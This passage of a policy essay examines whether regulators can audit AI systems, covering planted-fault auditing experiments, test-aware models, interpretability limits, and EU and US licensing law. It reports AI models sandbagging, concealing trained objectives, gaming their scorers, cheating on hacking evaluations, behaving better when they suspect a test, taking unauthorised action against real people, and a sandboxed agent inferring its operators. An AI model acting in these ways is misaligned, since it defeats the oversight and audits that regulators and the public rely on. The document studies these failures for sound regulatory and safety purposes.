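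Inspectors learn more from interviews about the developer's conduct than about the model's behaviour. Staff may be loyal or coached, and they often don't know the answer themselves when the model is opaque. Inspectors can also become too close to the staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo objects that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

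### Searching for planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the defects in real models, so nobody can directly measure what share of them auditors miss. Researchers instead plant a defect in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals, did not (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The result favours white-box access, but four teams and one model are a very small sample.

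Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI auditors that can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent with a chat window, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It found the same objective in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. The researchers had also used this exercise while developing the agent, so its score may be higher than it would be on a new problem. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to sort through many suspicious transcripts.

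None of these figures measures how often auditors raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, included harmless models to test this. Auditors received five models, two that concealed some of their abilities during tests and three that were harmless. The team that made the models had given some of the harmless ones odd habits to mislead the auditors.

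The auditors first had 160 person-hours, and could question the models and examine their internals but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two faulty ones, and recommended only the other faulty one for deployment. They then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught the fault they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but they also cleared the faulty model they had flagged before. They therefore classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

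In both rounds, the auditors detected 50 percent of the faulty systems. They wrongly rejected 100 percent of the sound systems in the first round and 67 percent in the second. Under the invented figures used earlier for a harm of 400, inspection would be worth −10 per system at the first round's rates and about 6.5 at the second's, whereas permitting the system without inspection was worth 37. Five models are far too few to establish either rate, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate one. The team that planted the faults was also trying to defeat the auditors, which most vendors are not. The auditors also ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later judged that the auditors would probably have caught both faulty models and cleared a second harmless one if they had used their best method on every model.

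That method was to train a model on a correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. It restored the hidden abilities of both faulty models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities. A regulator that cares only about what a system can do could use the higher score without settling whether the system had hidden anything.

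*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, is a much larger experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

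The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with only the functions of an ordinary chat window, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, had the target model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator the results. The white-box tools did less well. One that was meant to make the models more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent, because the models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

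The *AuditBench* results complicate the argument for white-box access, because the investigator often had internal evidence that suggested the right answer and failed to use it. For example, one tool revealed that a model was attending to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was rigging its solutions to pass specific tests. Expertise and good tools therefore matter as well as access. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same evidence.

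The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool added more than about two percentage points to what the investigator achieved by chatting with the model. Nobody knows which group's faults resemble those that arise by accident in commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that accidental faults may be harder to find than deliberately trained ones, because they may be spread more diffusely through a model.

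A newer tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Anthropic tried the tool on a model whose single hidden motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the data that had implanted the motive identified it in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the new tool, and in less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools.

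| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Faults found | False alarms on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exercise, March 2025, human teams | Internals, except for one team | 3 of 4 teams | No harmless models |
| Anthropic, July 2025, AI agents | Chat, internals, training data | 13%; 42% when pooled | No harmless models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | Questions, internals | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
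| Taylor and colleagues, second round | The same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI agent | Chat only | 35.5% | No harmless models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI agent | Chat plus the best outside tool | 58.0% | No harmless models |
| Anthropic, May 2026, AI agent | Activations as text, no implanting data | 12–15% | No harmless models |

The rows aren't comparable because the faults, rules and auditors all differed. But they give little support to the assumption that a competent audit of a language model will find most serious hidden faults. The Taylor experiment is the only one in the table that measured false alarms, and its results were very poor.

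### Models that recognise a test

A clean test result is evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, although they also list audits that a company could manipulate among the open problems. Assuming consistent behavior is reasonable for a triage model that receives a row of numbers, since a test record looks like any other record, but it is no longer safe for large language models.

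Fortune (2025) reported in October that the newly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its evaluators, during a rather clumsy test for political flattery, that it thought they were testing it. Models already commonly recognized tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes research on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which the then-leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

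There is also some evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, describes an experiment on models' written reasoning. When the researchers removed passages where a model considered that it might be in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted such passages, it decreased. So a model that behaves well in an audit may behave worse elsewhere.

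Auditors can't count on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicions by translating Claude's activations into text. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, it found signs that Claude recognised the test in 16 percent of cases, though Claude never mentioned it. It found such signs on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations, the figure was less than 1 percent. These numbers depend on a translation tool that makes mistakes, but the difference between tests and real use is large.

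Models can also react to who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models identical tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. Across 280 identities, the average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, for instance, Claude reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said. A few individuals produced much larger changes. In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, most shifted in the same direction. In the main experiment, the models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 percent of their reasoning traces, so an auditor who read the traces would rarely notice that the models were reacting to it.

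Zhong and colleagues didn't test government inspectors. Still, a regulator that logs in under its own name gives a model the same sort of clue, so it would be sensible to run part of any audit through accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts.

Chiodo would go further and sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies in Krywko's article that nobody can anticipate new problems from random samples of real use. A capacity condition adds another difficulty, because a system awaiting permission has no real use to sample. Replaying old patient records helps an auditor test a triage model, but an assistant that takes actions over several days leaves no equivalent record until somebody deploys it.

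### How far interpretability has come

If a model's behaviour in tests can mislead, auditors would like to read its reasons directly from its internals. For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to make this possible by working out the complete mechanisms of neural networks. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been useful, and Anthropic bases monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

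The translations are unreliable partly because of how the tool is trained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions became more informative during training, but they sometimes include invented details, such as phrases that appear nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but an invented motive is much harder to catch. Anthropic's own researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. A regulator should likewise investigate further before treating a translated thought as a finding.

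The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey worries that auditors will learn less and less from a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Developers have some control over how readable a model's written reasoning is, but an auditor who inspects a finished model cannot change it.

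### What "able to audit" can mean

Many consequential systems are far simpler than an opaque model. Banks and hospitals have long used scoring systems that add up points for a few facts in a table, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. An inspector can read every rule in such a system. If a triage score subtracted points for asthma, a doctor would see that rule and ask about it.

The inspector can also try every possible input. A model with ten yes-or-no questions distinguishes 1,024 kinds of patient. With twelve questions and five possible answers to each, there are about 244 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can run through. The inspector can then verify, without any statistics, that a worse heart rate never lowers a patient's priority. Auditing a system like this can therefore mean learning what it will do with every patient it could ever see, though the inspector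 could still be wrong about whether the data were sound or the scores reflect good medicine.

Our hospital's neural network is opaque, but it performs one task, and doctors eventually learn which patients were seriously ill. An audit can therefore establish an upper limit on its failure rate for a specified population, and separately for any group with enough records. White-box access also lets the auditor search for the worst cases, and the vendor's records help the auditor judge whether the test data can be trusted. The result is no longer valid when the vendor changes the model or the hospital starts seeing different patients.

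A regulator has to claim much less about a general-purpose language model. No sample represents all its uses, and the model may recognise the sample as a test. Present methods cannot establish that the model is safe in general. The regulator can honestly report only what competent people found when they spent a stated time looking for a stated list of faults, with access to the internals, the records and the staff. If the law permits only a particular use, such as summarising patients' notes for a doctor who checks them, the auditor can test that use as thoroughly as it can test the triage model.

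A regulator can support its report by measuring its own detection rate on planted faults. If its auditors find every one of n planted faults, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that their detection rate for faults of that kind is above 0.05^(1/n). Finding five out of five shows only that the rate is above about 55 percent, and finding ten out of ten shows that it is above about 74 percent. In the earlier example with a harm of 10,000, an inspection had to find about 91 percent of defects to be better than a ban. To demonstrate that rate, the auditors would have to find more than 30 planted faults in a row. The exercise must also include harmless models, or auditors could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

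## How the condition can be written into law

A capacity condition for hospital triage could be as short as two sentences: "No hospital may use a system that ranks emergency patients until a certifying body has confirmed that the health regulator can audit such systems, and until the regulator has audited that system. The regulator must decide within four months of receiving a complete application."

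These sentences don't specify which systems count, what the vendor must hand over, who the certifying body is, or whether the hospital may switch the model on if four months pass without an answer. The EU's AI Act and several American proposals deal with most of these points, though usually for rules that work quite differently.

### Which systems the rule covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and the triage of emergency patients. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. When a law defines the systems it covers by their use, that use usually indicates a regulator that knows the field.

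It also tempts vendors to understate a system's use, for instance by selling a triage model as a way to shorten queues. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July and addressed this problem for AI in regulated products. Under the amended Act, software whose failure would endanger health is a safety component, even if its maker calls it a convenience, while software that serves only convenience or efficiency is not.

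American drafters have tended to define models by their power. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, concerns "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead covers systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The amount of computing used in training is fairly easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since a far smaller model can do serious harm in an emergency department.

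The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. This may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If deploying a covered model without permission were illegal, developers would need to know the threshold in advance.

### What the maker must show

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its maker must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. *Article 43* provides two main procedures for this. Under internal control, the maker checks its own system and declares that it complies. Under the other, a notified body (a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products) examines the maker's quality management and technical documentation.

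Most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and triage, need only internal control. Makers of biometric systems may also choose internal control if they have followed harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write to show makers how to comply. If neither these standards nor official substitutes exist, they must go to a notified body. Makers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

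A triage system that counts as a medical device is on both lists, and the Omnibus clarifies that the product law's procedure applies. So an outsider will examine our hospital's model beforehand only if medical device law requires it. Otherwise the vendor's own declaration is enough, without any audit of the model.

Annex VII of the Act lets a notified body see the training and test data, demand further tests and run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and every other reasonable means of checking has failed. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, sets a similar sequence for national market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. They get full access to the documentation and data, but they get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if testing and document checks have proved insufficient.

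This sequence protects trade secrets, and for a triage model it probably doesn't hinder the audit much, because the data and documents are so informative. It works badly for opaque language models, because a neural network's source code mostly shows how the developer trained and runs it, while what the model has learned is in the parameters, which Article 74 does not mention. An auditor who has to exhaust the other methods first may also run out of time, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors did. A capacity condition with a deadline should therefore either give auditors the parameters from the start or pause the deadline while they and the vendor argue about access.

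The Omnibus broadens the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and its officials can enter business premises, question staff and record their answers. A company that refuses can face daily penalties. The power to question staff is valuable because, as Chiodo argued, auditors often learn most from people. But officials can enter only premises in the EU, and many of the engineers who build frontier models work in California.

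The law must also decide when an old audit expires. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after their release, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This partly answers Guha and colleagues' worry about constant updates, but a new assessment could still delay a fix that a hospital needs and nobody foresaw.

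### Who certifies that the regulator is able

Someone has to declare the regulator ready to audit the system, and most of those who could do so have reasons to misjudge it. A regulator that certifies itself might claim to be ready because it wants the work, or deny it because nobody can blame it for a system it never approved. Vendors and hospitals would lobby a minister every week. An independent tester who plants faults in a system and checks whether the regulator finds them would be harder to influence.

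The AI Act largely leaves governments to judge whether their own regulators have adequate resources. *Article 70*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. These must include enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, according to the fuller text in Springlex's *Article 70 Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*. Each state assesses every two years whether those resources are adequate and reports to the Commission, under the provision that myctrl.tools reproduces as *Article 70.6*. The Commission passes the report to a board for discussion and possible recommendations. A finding that resources are inadequate has no effect on the legality of any AI system.

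*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside a system, it can ask the AI Office for that information under a provision of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, but the request does not itself take the system off the market.

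The rules for notified bodies are stricter. A body applies for particular codes from a list of 22 that the Omnibus created for types of AI, and it may assess only the types for which a national authority has designated it. Eleven of the codes refer to product laws, three to biometric uses and eight to technologies, such as machine learning on images.

If the Act requires a notified body to assess a system and none holds the right codes, nobody can issue the certificate and the maker cannot sell the system. This is in effect a condition on the capacity of private assessors rather than the regulator.

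The EU AI Act's condition is not very demanding. To become a notified body, an organisation must show independence, sound procedures and expert staff, but the Act doesn't require it to show how many deliberately planted faults it can find. A single code covers all generative AI, from a program that drafts letters to one that summarises patients' notes. For 18 months from July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them without a designation under the Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

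Elsewhere the Act adjusts the amount of inspection to the number of inspectors. The Commission may extend outside assessment to triage, hiring and the other uses that now need only internal control, but in deciding it must consider whether notified bodies have adequate capacity. A staff shortage at those bodies is therefore a reason to let makers keep assessing themselves, whereas under a capacity condition it would keep the systems out of use.

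### What silence means

When an authority misses its deadline, the law can treat its silence as approval or as refusal. The US Food and Drug Administration works under both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its application, unless the agency objects. But it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. In 2016, Congress changed the default in the US chemicals law so that silence no longer counts as permission.

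The choice matters most when the regulator can't keep up. Take the invented figures used earlier, with the inspector who detects 60 percent of defective systems, and suppose that the regulator manages to inspect only 40 percent of applications within four months. Under silence as approval, the other 60 percent go into use after four months without an inspection. Under silence as refusal, assume that they never go into use. The expected values per system are:

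| Harm of a defective system | No inspection required | Silence as approval | Silence as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 400 | 37 | 33.2 | 15.6 |
| H = 1,500 | −18 | −8.6 | 6.8 |

In the first row, treating the regulator's silence as approval is much better than treating it as refusal. It is still worse than having no requirement, because most systems wait four months for an inspection that never happens. In the second row, treating silence as refusal is the only rule with a positive value.

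The two defaults differ only in how they treat systems that nobody inspected. Approving such a system after four months brings an expected benefit of 0.95 × 52 = 49.4 and an expected harm of 0.05H, so approval is the better default when H is below 988. The share of applications that the regulator inspects changes how much the default matters but not which default is better. A legislature can therefore choose a default without predicting the regulator's budget, although it still needs some idea of how common and how harmful defects are.

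If a regulator's silence past the deadline counts as approval, vendors gain by filing many applications at once, and an overworked official may refuse the last few to be safe. If silence counts as refusal, the regulator has little reason to hurry. Deadlines usually run from a "complete" application, so an official can gain time by asking for one more document. A statute could allow only one such request.

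Another solution is to have an approved outside auditor take over the audit when the deadline expires, at the vendor's expense. The Omnibus has a similar rule for high-risk systems that are under the AI Office's supervision and need an outside assessment before sale. The AI Office is responsible for these assessments but must entrust them to notified bodies, which the maker pays directly. Under this solution, our hospital's vendor could get its audit even if the regulator is understaffed, as long as the outside auditors aren't just as short of qualified people.

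### Europe's delay

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone them until standards and other support for makers were available. Even without that support, the duties would have applied by 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and by 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, according to the law firm CMS in *Digital omnibus on AI*.

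The Parliament and the Council dropped the condition but kept the dates. The final text entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. In the preamble, the European Union blames the delay on standards and national authorities not being ready in time.

The EU responded to a shortage of standards and supervisors by delaying the rules through the Omnibus and letting deployment go ahead. A capacity condition is meant for just such a shortage, and would have delayed deployment until the authorities were ready.

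There is a decent case for the delay, because makers can't easily comply with requirements that nobody has translated into technical terms, and guessing is expensive. CMS describes the postponement as an acknowledgement that compliance must be "technically and institutionally feasible". The difficulty of complying is a good reason not to punish makers for missing paperwork, but a weaker one for letting unexamined systems into use, because the patients and job applicants who bear the risk didn't cause the delay either. Other laws, such as those on data protection and medical devices, still protect them.

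The effects will also last beyond 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before then also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the Annex III date applies and our vendor sells the triage model to one hospital in November 2027, it can supply the same model to every other hospital in the EU without meeting the new requirements. This gives the vendor a reason to rush the first sale and then avoid improving the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

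A capacity condition could adapt the Commission's abandoned proposal by making deployment wait until the regulator is ready or until a backstop date, whichever comes first. The backstop would answer the objection that a temporary ban can become permanent. But it would let unexamined systems into use on that date, which is the worst outcome in the example with a harm of 1,500. A backstop is therefore suitable only for less harmful systems.

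### Proposals in Washington

Executive Order 14409 asks federal agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. If the agencies haven't finished evaluating a model after 30 days, the developer can go ahead, so the agencies' capacity to evaluate it doesn't affect whether its release is legal.

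An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Arnold & Porter also notes that the order doesn't specify consequences for developers who don't participate, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government might use the review to extract concessions. A developer that sells a lot to the government may not feel entirely free to decline.

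The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would go further by setting up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbidding developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part and handed over what the department asked for. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Legality would depend only on whether the developer cooperated with the inspection, so a developer that had handed everything over could deploy even if the department did not know how to use the material.

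In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote. They argued in a letter that industry-led evaluations were not enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation with burdensome rules and signalled that the House would not act before the November election. President Trump dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

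Senator Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. A Republican objection blocked it in late September. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October that Warner would keep trying (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

A third group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, discussed letting the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft also included a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to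 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

A power to block a model gives the government the final decision, but it is almost the opposite of a capacity condition, because officials have to judge a model unsafe before they can stop it. The less they understand the model, the harder that judgment is to defend in court. The table compares what each rule does when the inspector can't adequately assess the model.

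| Rule | Status | What makes deployment lawful | If the inspector cannot audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | Applies from December 2027 | The maker's own declaration | Deployment goes ahead |
| AI Act, notified body | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A certificate | Deployment waits |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | No permission needed | Deployment goes ahead |
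| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | The developer's cooperation | Deployment goes ahead |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Talks stalled in September 2026 | No government order against it | Deployment goes ahead |
| Capacity condition | Not enacted in this form | A regulator able to audit | Deployment waits |

### Licensing and free speech

American lawmakers face a further obstacle, because a rule that forbids publication until an official agrees is a prior restraint on speech, which courts treat with great suspicion. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that they would have licensed it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure could delay a lawful film for too long.

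The court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof. The censor has a short period, fixed in advance, to either license the film or go to court to stop it, and a judge must then decide promptly. In a 1971 case on obscene imports, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start court proceedings and allowed another 60 days to finish them.

*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) is even closer to a capacity condition. Dallas required sexually oriented businesses to have a licence. The police chief had 30 days to decide, but could not issue a licence until the health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. The Supreme Court held that the city could not enforce this scheme against businesses engaged in protected expression, because an applicant might wait indefinitely. The readiness version of the capacity condition allows the same indefinite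 wait by design, since the applicant waits for inspectors whom the regulator may not have hired.

These cases apply only if releasing a model counts as speech, which remains an open question. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein* that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

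That reasoning fits a model's parameters less well. Researchers do publish and study them, but nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. Early in a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was also not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The answer may also depend on what the rule regulates. A hospital that uses a model to rank patients isn't publishing anything, and the government has long required approval for medical devices. A developer that posts its model's parameters online for anyone to download has a much better claim to be speaking. A capacity condition is therefore easier to defend when it covers high-risk uses than when it covers the release of frontier models.

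Even if a release is speech, the strict deadlines may not always apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for park permits that did not depend on an event's message. A government could argue that an audit concerns what a model does, not what it expresses. The argument would be easier to defend for a test of hacking ability than for a test of political flattery.

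Since nobody knows how courts would rule, a cautious drafter would design a rule on frontier models to survive the strict test. The regulator would have a few weeks to examine the model, and would then have to allow the release or go to court. Warner's 45 days might be short enough, but the four-month inspection in the example would be hard to defend. The rule could then no longer treat the regulator's silence as a refusal, so it would lose most of the capacity condition. A voluntary scheme avoids much of the problem, unless officials apply enough pressure to make it effectively compulsory. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island commission's practice of advising distributors which books were objectionable, because police visits followed the advice.

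### Promises about source code

Trade agreements can also restrict what inspectors may demand. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars the three countries from making access to source code a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person of another member country. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the code. If our triage vendor were Canadian, a US rule barring hospitals from using its model until the vendor hands over the code would appear to breach the article.

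The second paragraph of the article makes an exception for regulators and courts. They may require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. An inspector who suspects that the Canadian model makes asthmatic patients wait too long can therefore demand its source code.

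It is less clear whether the exception covers an inspection that every system must pass before anyone may use it. A government could say that each audit is a specific inspection of a specific product. The vendor could reply that if routine inspections counted, the rule would have no effect, since a country could demand everybody's code just by calling the demand an inspection. The agreement also has a general exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, which would support audits of a triage model more than audits of software that screens job applicants.

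It is also unclear whether the article covers parameters. They are not source code in the ordinary sense, and a list of numbers does not easily fit the agreement's definition of an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. If the article does not cover parameters, a regulator could demand them without demanding the source code, and they are the part of an opaque model that auditors most need to examine.

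The safer course is to copy the structure of Article 74 of the AI Act. The statute would let the regulator routinely test the model and examine its documents and data, but demand source code only when auditing a named system and only with a written reason. The regulator could also run its analyses on the vendor's servers, as Casper and colleagues suggest. That would protect the vendor's secrets but might not avoid the ban, which covers access to the code as well as its transfer.

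## Where the capacity to audit would come from

A statute can entitle a regulator to a model's parameters without providing staff who can analyze them. To audit the triage model, the health regulator in the hospital case would need specialists, computing power, a secure place to run the model and enough time before its deadline. A few governments have begun to assemble teams of such specialists, mostly for frontier models, but these teams often depend on access that a company or another government can withdraw.

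### What an audit uses up

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has existed since 2023, is a good guide to what auditing costs. Computing power affects an audit's result as well as its speed. Evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent can use on a test task, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes how difficult a task the agent can solve. An auditor with a small budget will therefore tend to underestimate what a system can do, which makes approval more likely when the danger lies in the system's abilities.

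Auditors also need specialists to review what the system did, because a score can mislead. In July 2026 the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Auditors need secure facilities because an audit can itself hurt people. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. In another experiment, the institute put an open-source agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

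A triage model that returns a priority number poses no such danger. The health regulator would need a secure room mainly to protect patients' records and the vendor's secrets.

### How many auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight from the United States and one from the EU that covers large online platforms. They split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and asked who did each part. Public bodies did more of the work where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive or a few large firms dominated the industry.

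In aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. There are too many kinds of radio device for officials to examine each one, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the riskiest tests of models, especially those that need access to the models' internals. They would leave most audits of a company's management and security, along with standard black-box tests, to private auditors under public oversight. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. Instead, they assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. That assumption is plausible, but it is also the one that most needs testing.

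They then estimated how many auditing staff AI would need by counting the staff in other fields and scaling those numbers to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

| Field | Public auditing staff in the US | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
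| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues infer from the riskier fields that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU may need hundreds of AI auditors. They acknowledge that the individual figures are very rough. The nuclear estimate, for example, extrapolates from 36 people in a market of only about half a billion dollars. Revenue is also a poor measure of the work, since a model that sells ten times as well takes no longer to audit. The industry has grown several times over since 2024, and at $100 billion in revenue the aviation rate would imply about 2,900 auditors, but that figure is not a sound basis for hiring.

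Their other estimate, which adds up the tasks in an audit, is more useful. For one new general-purpose model in a high-risk scenario, they expected each of four kinds of testing to take 10 to 100 person-months. These included attacks on the model by experts in fields such as biological weapons, and studies of how people behave when they use it. Adding smaller tasks, such as running standard benchmarks and judging the results, brings the total to about 47 to 430 person-months. The likely range is narrower, because the tasks are unlikely to all hit their lowest estimates or all hit their highest.

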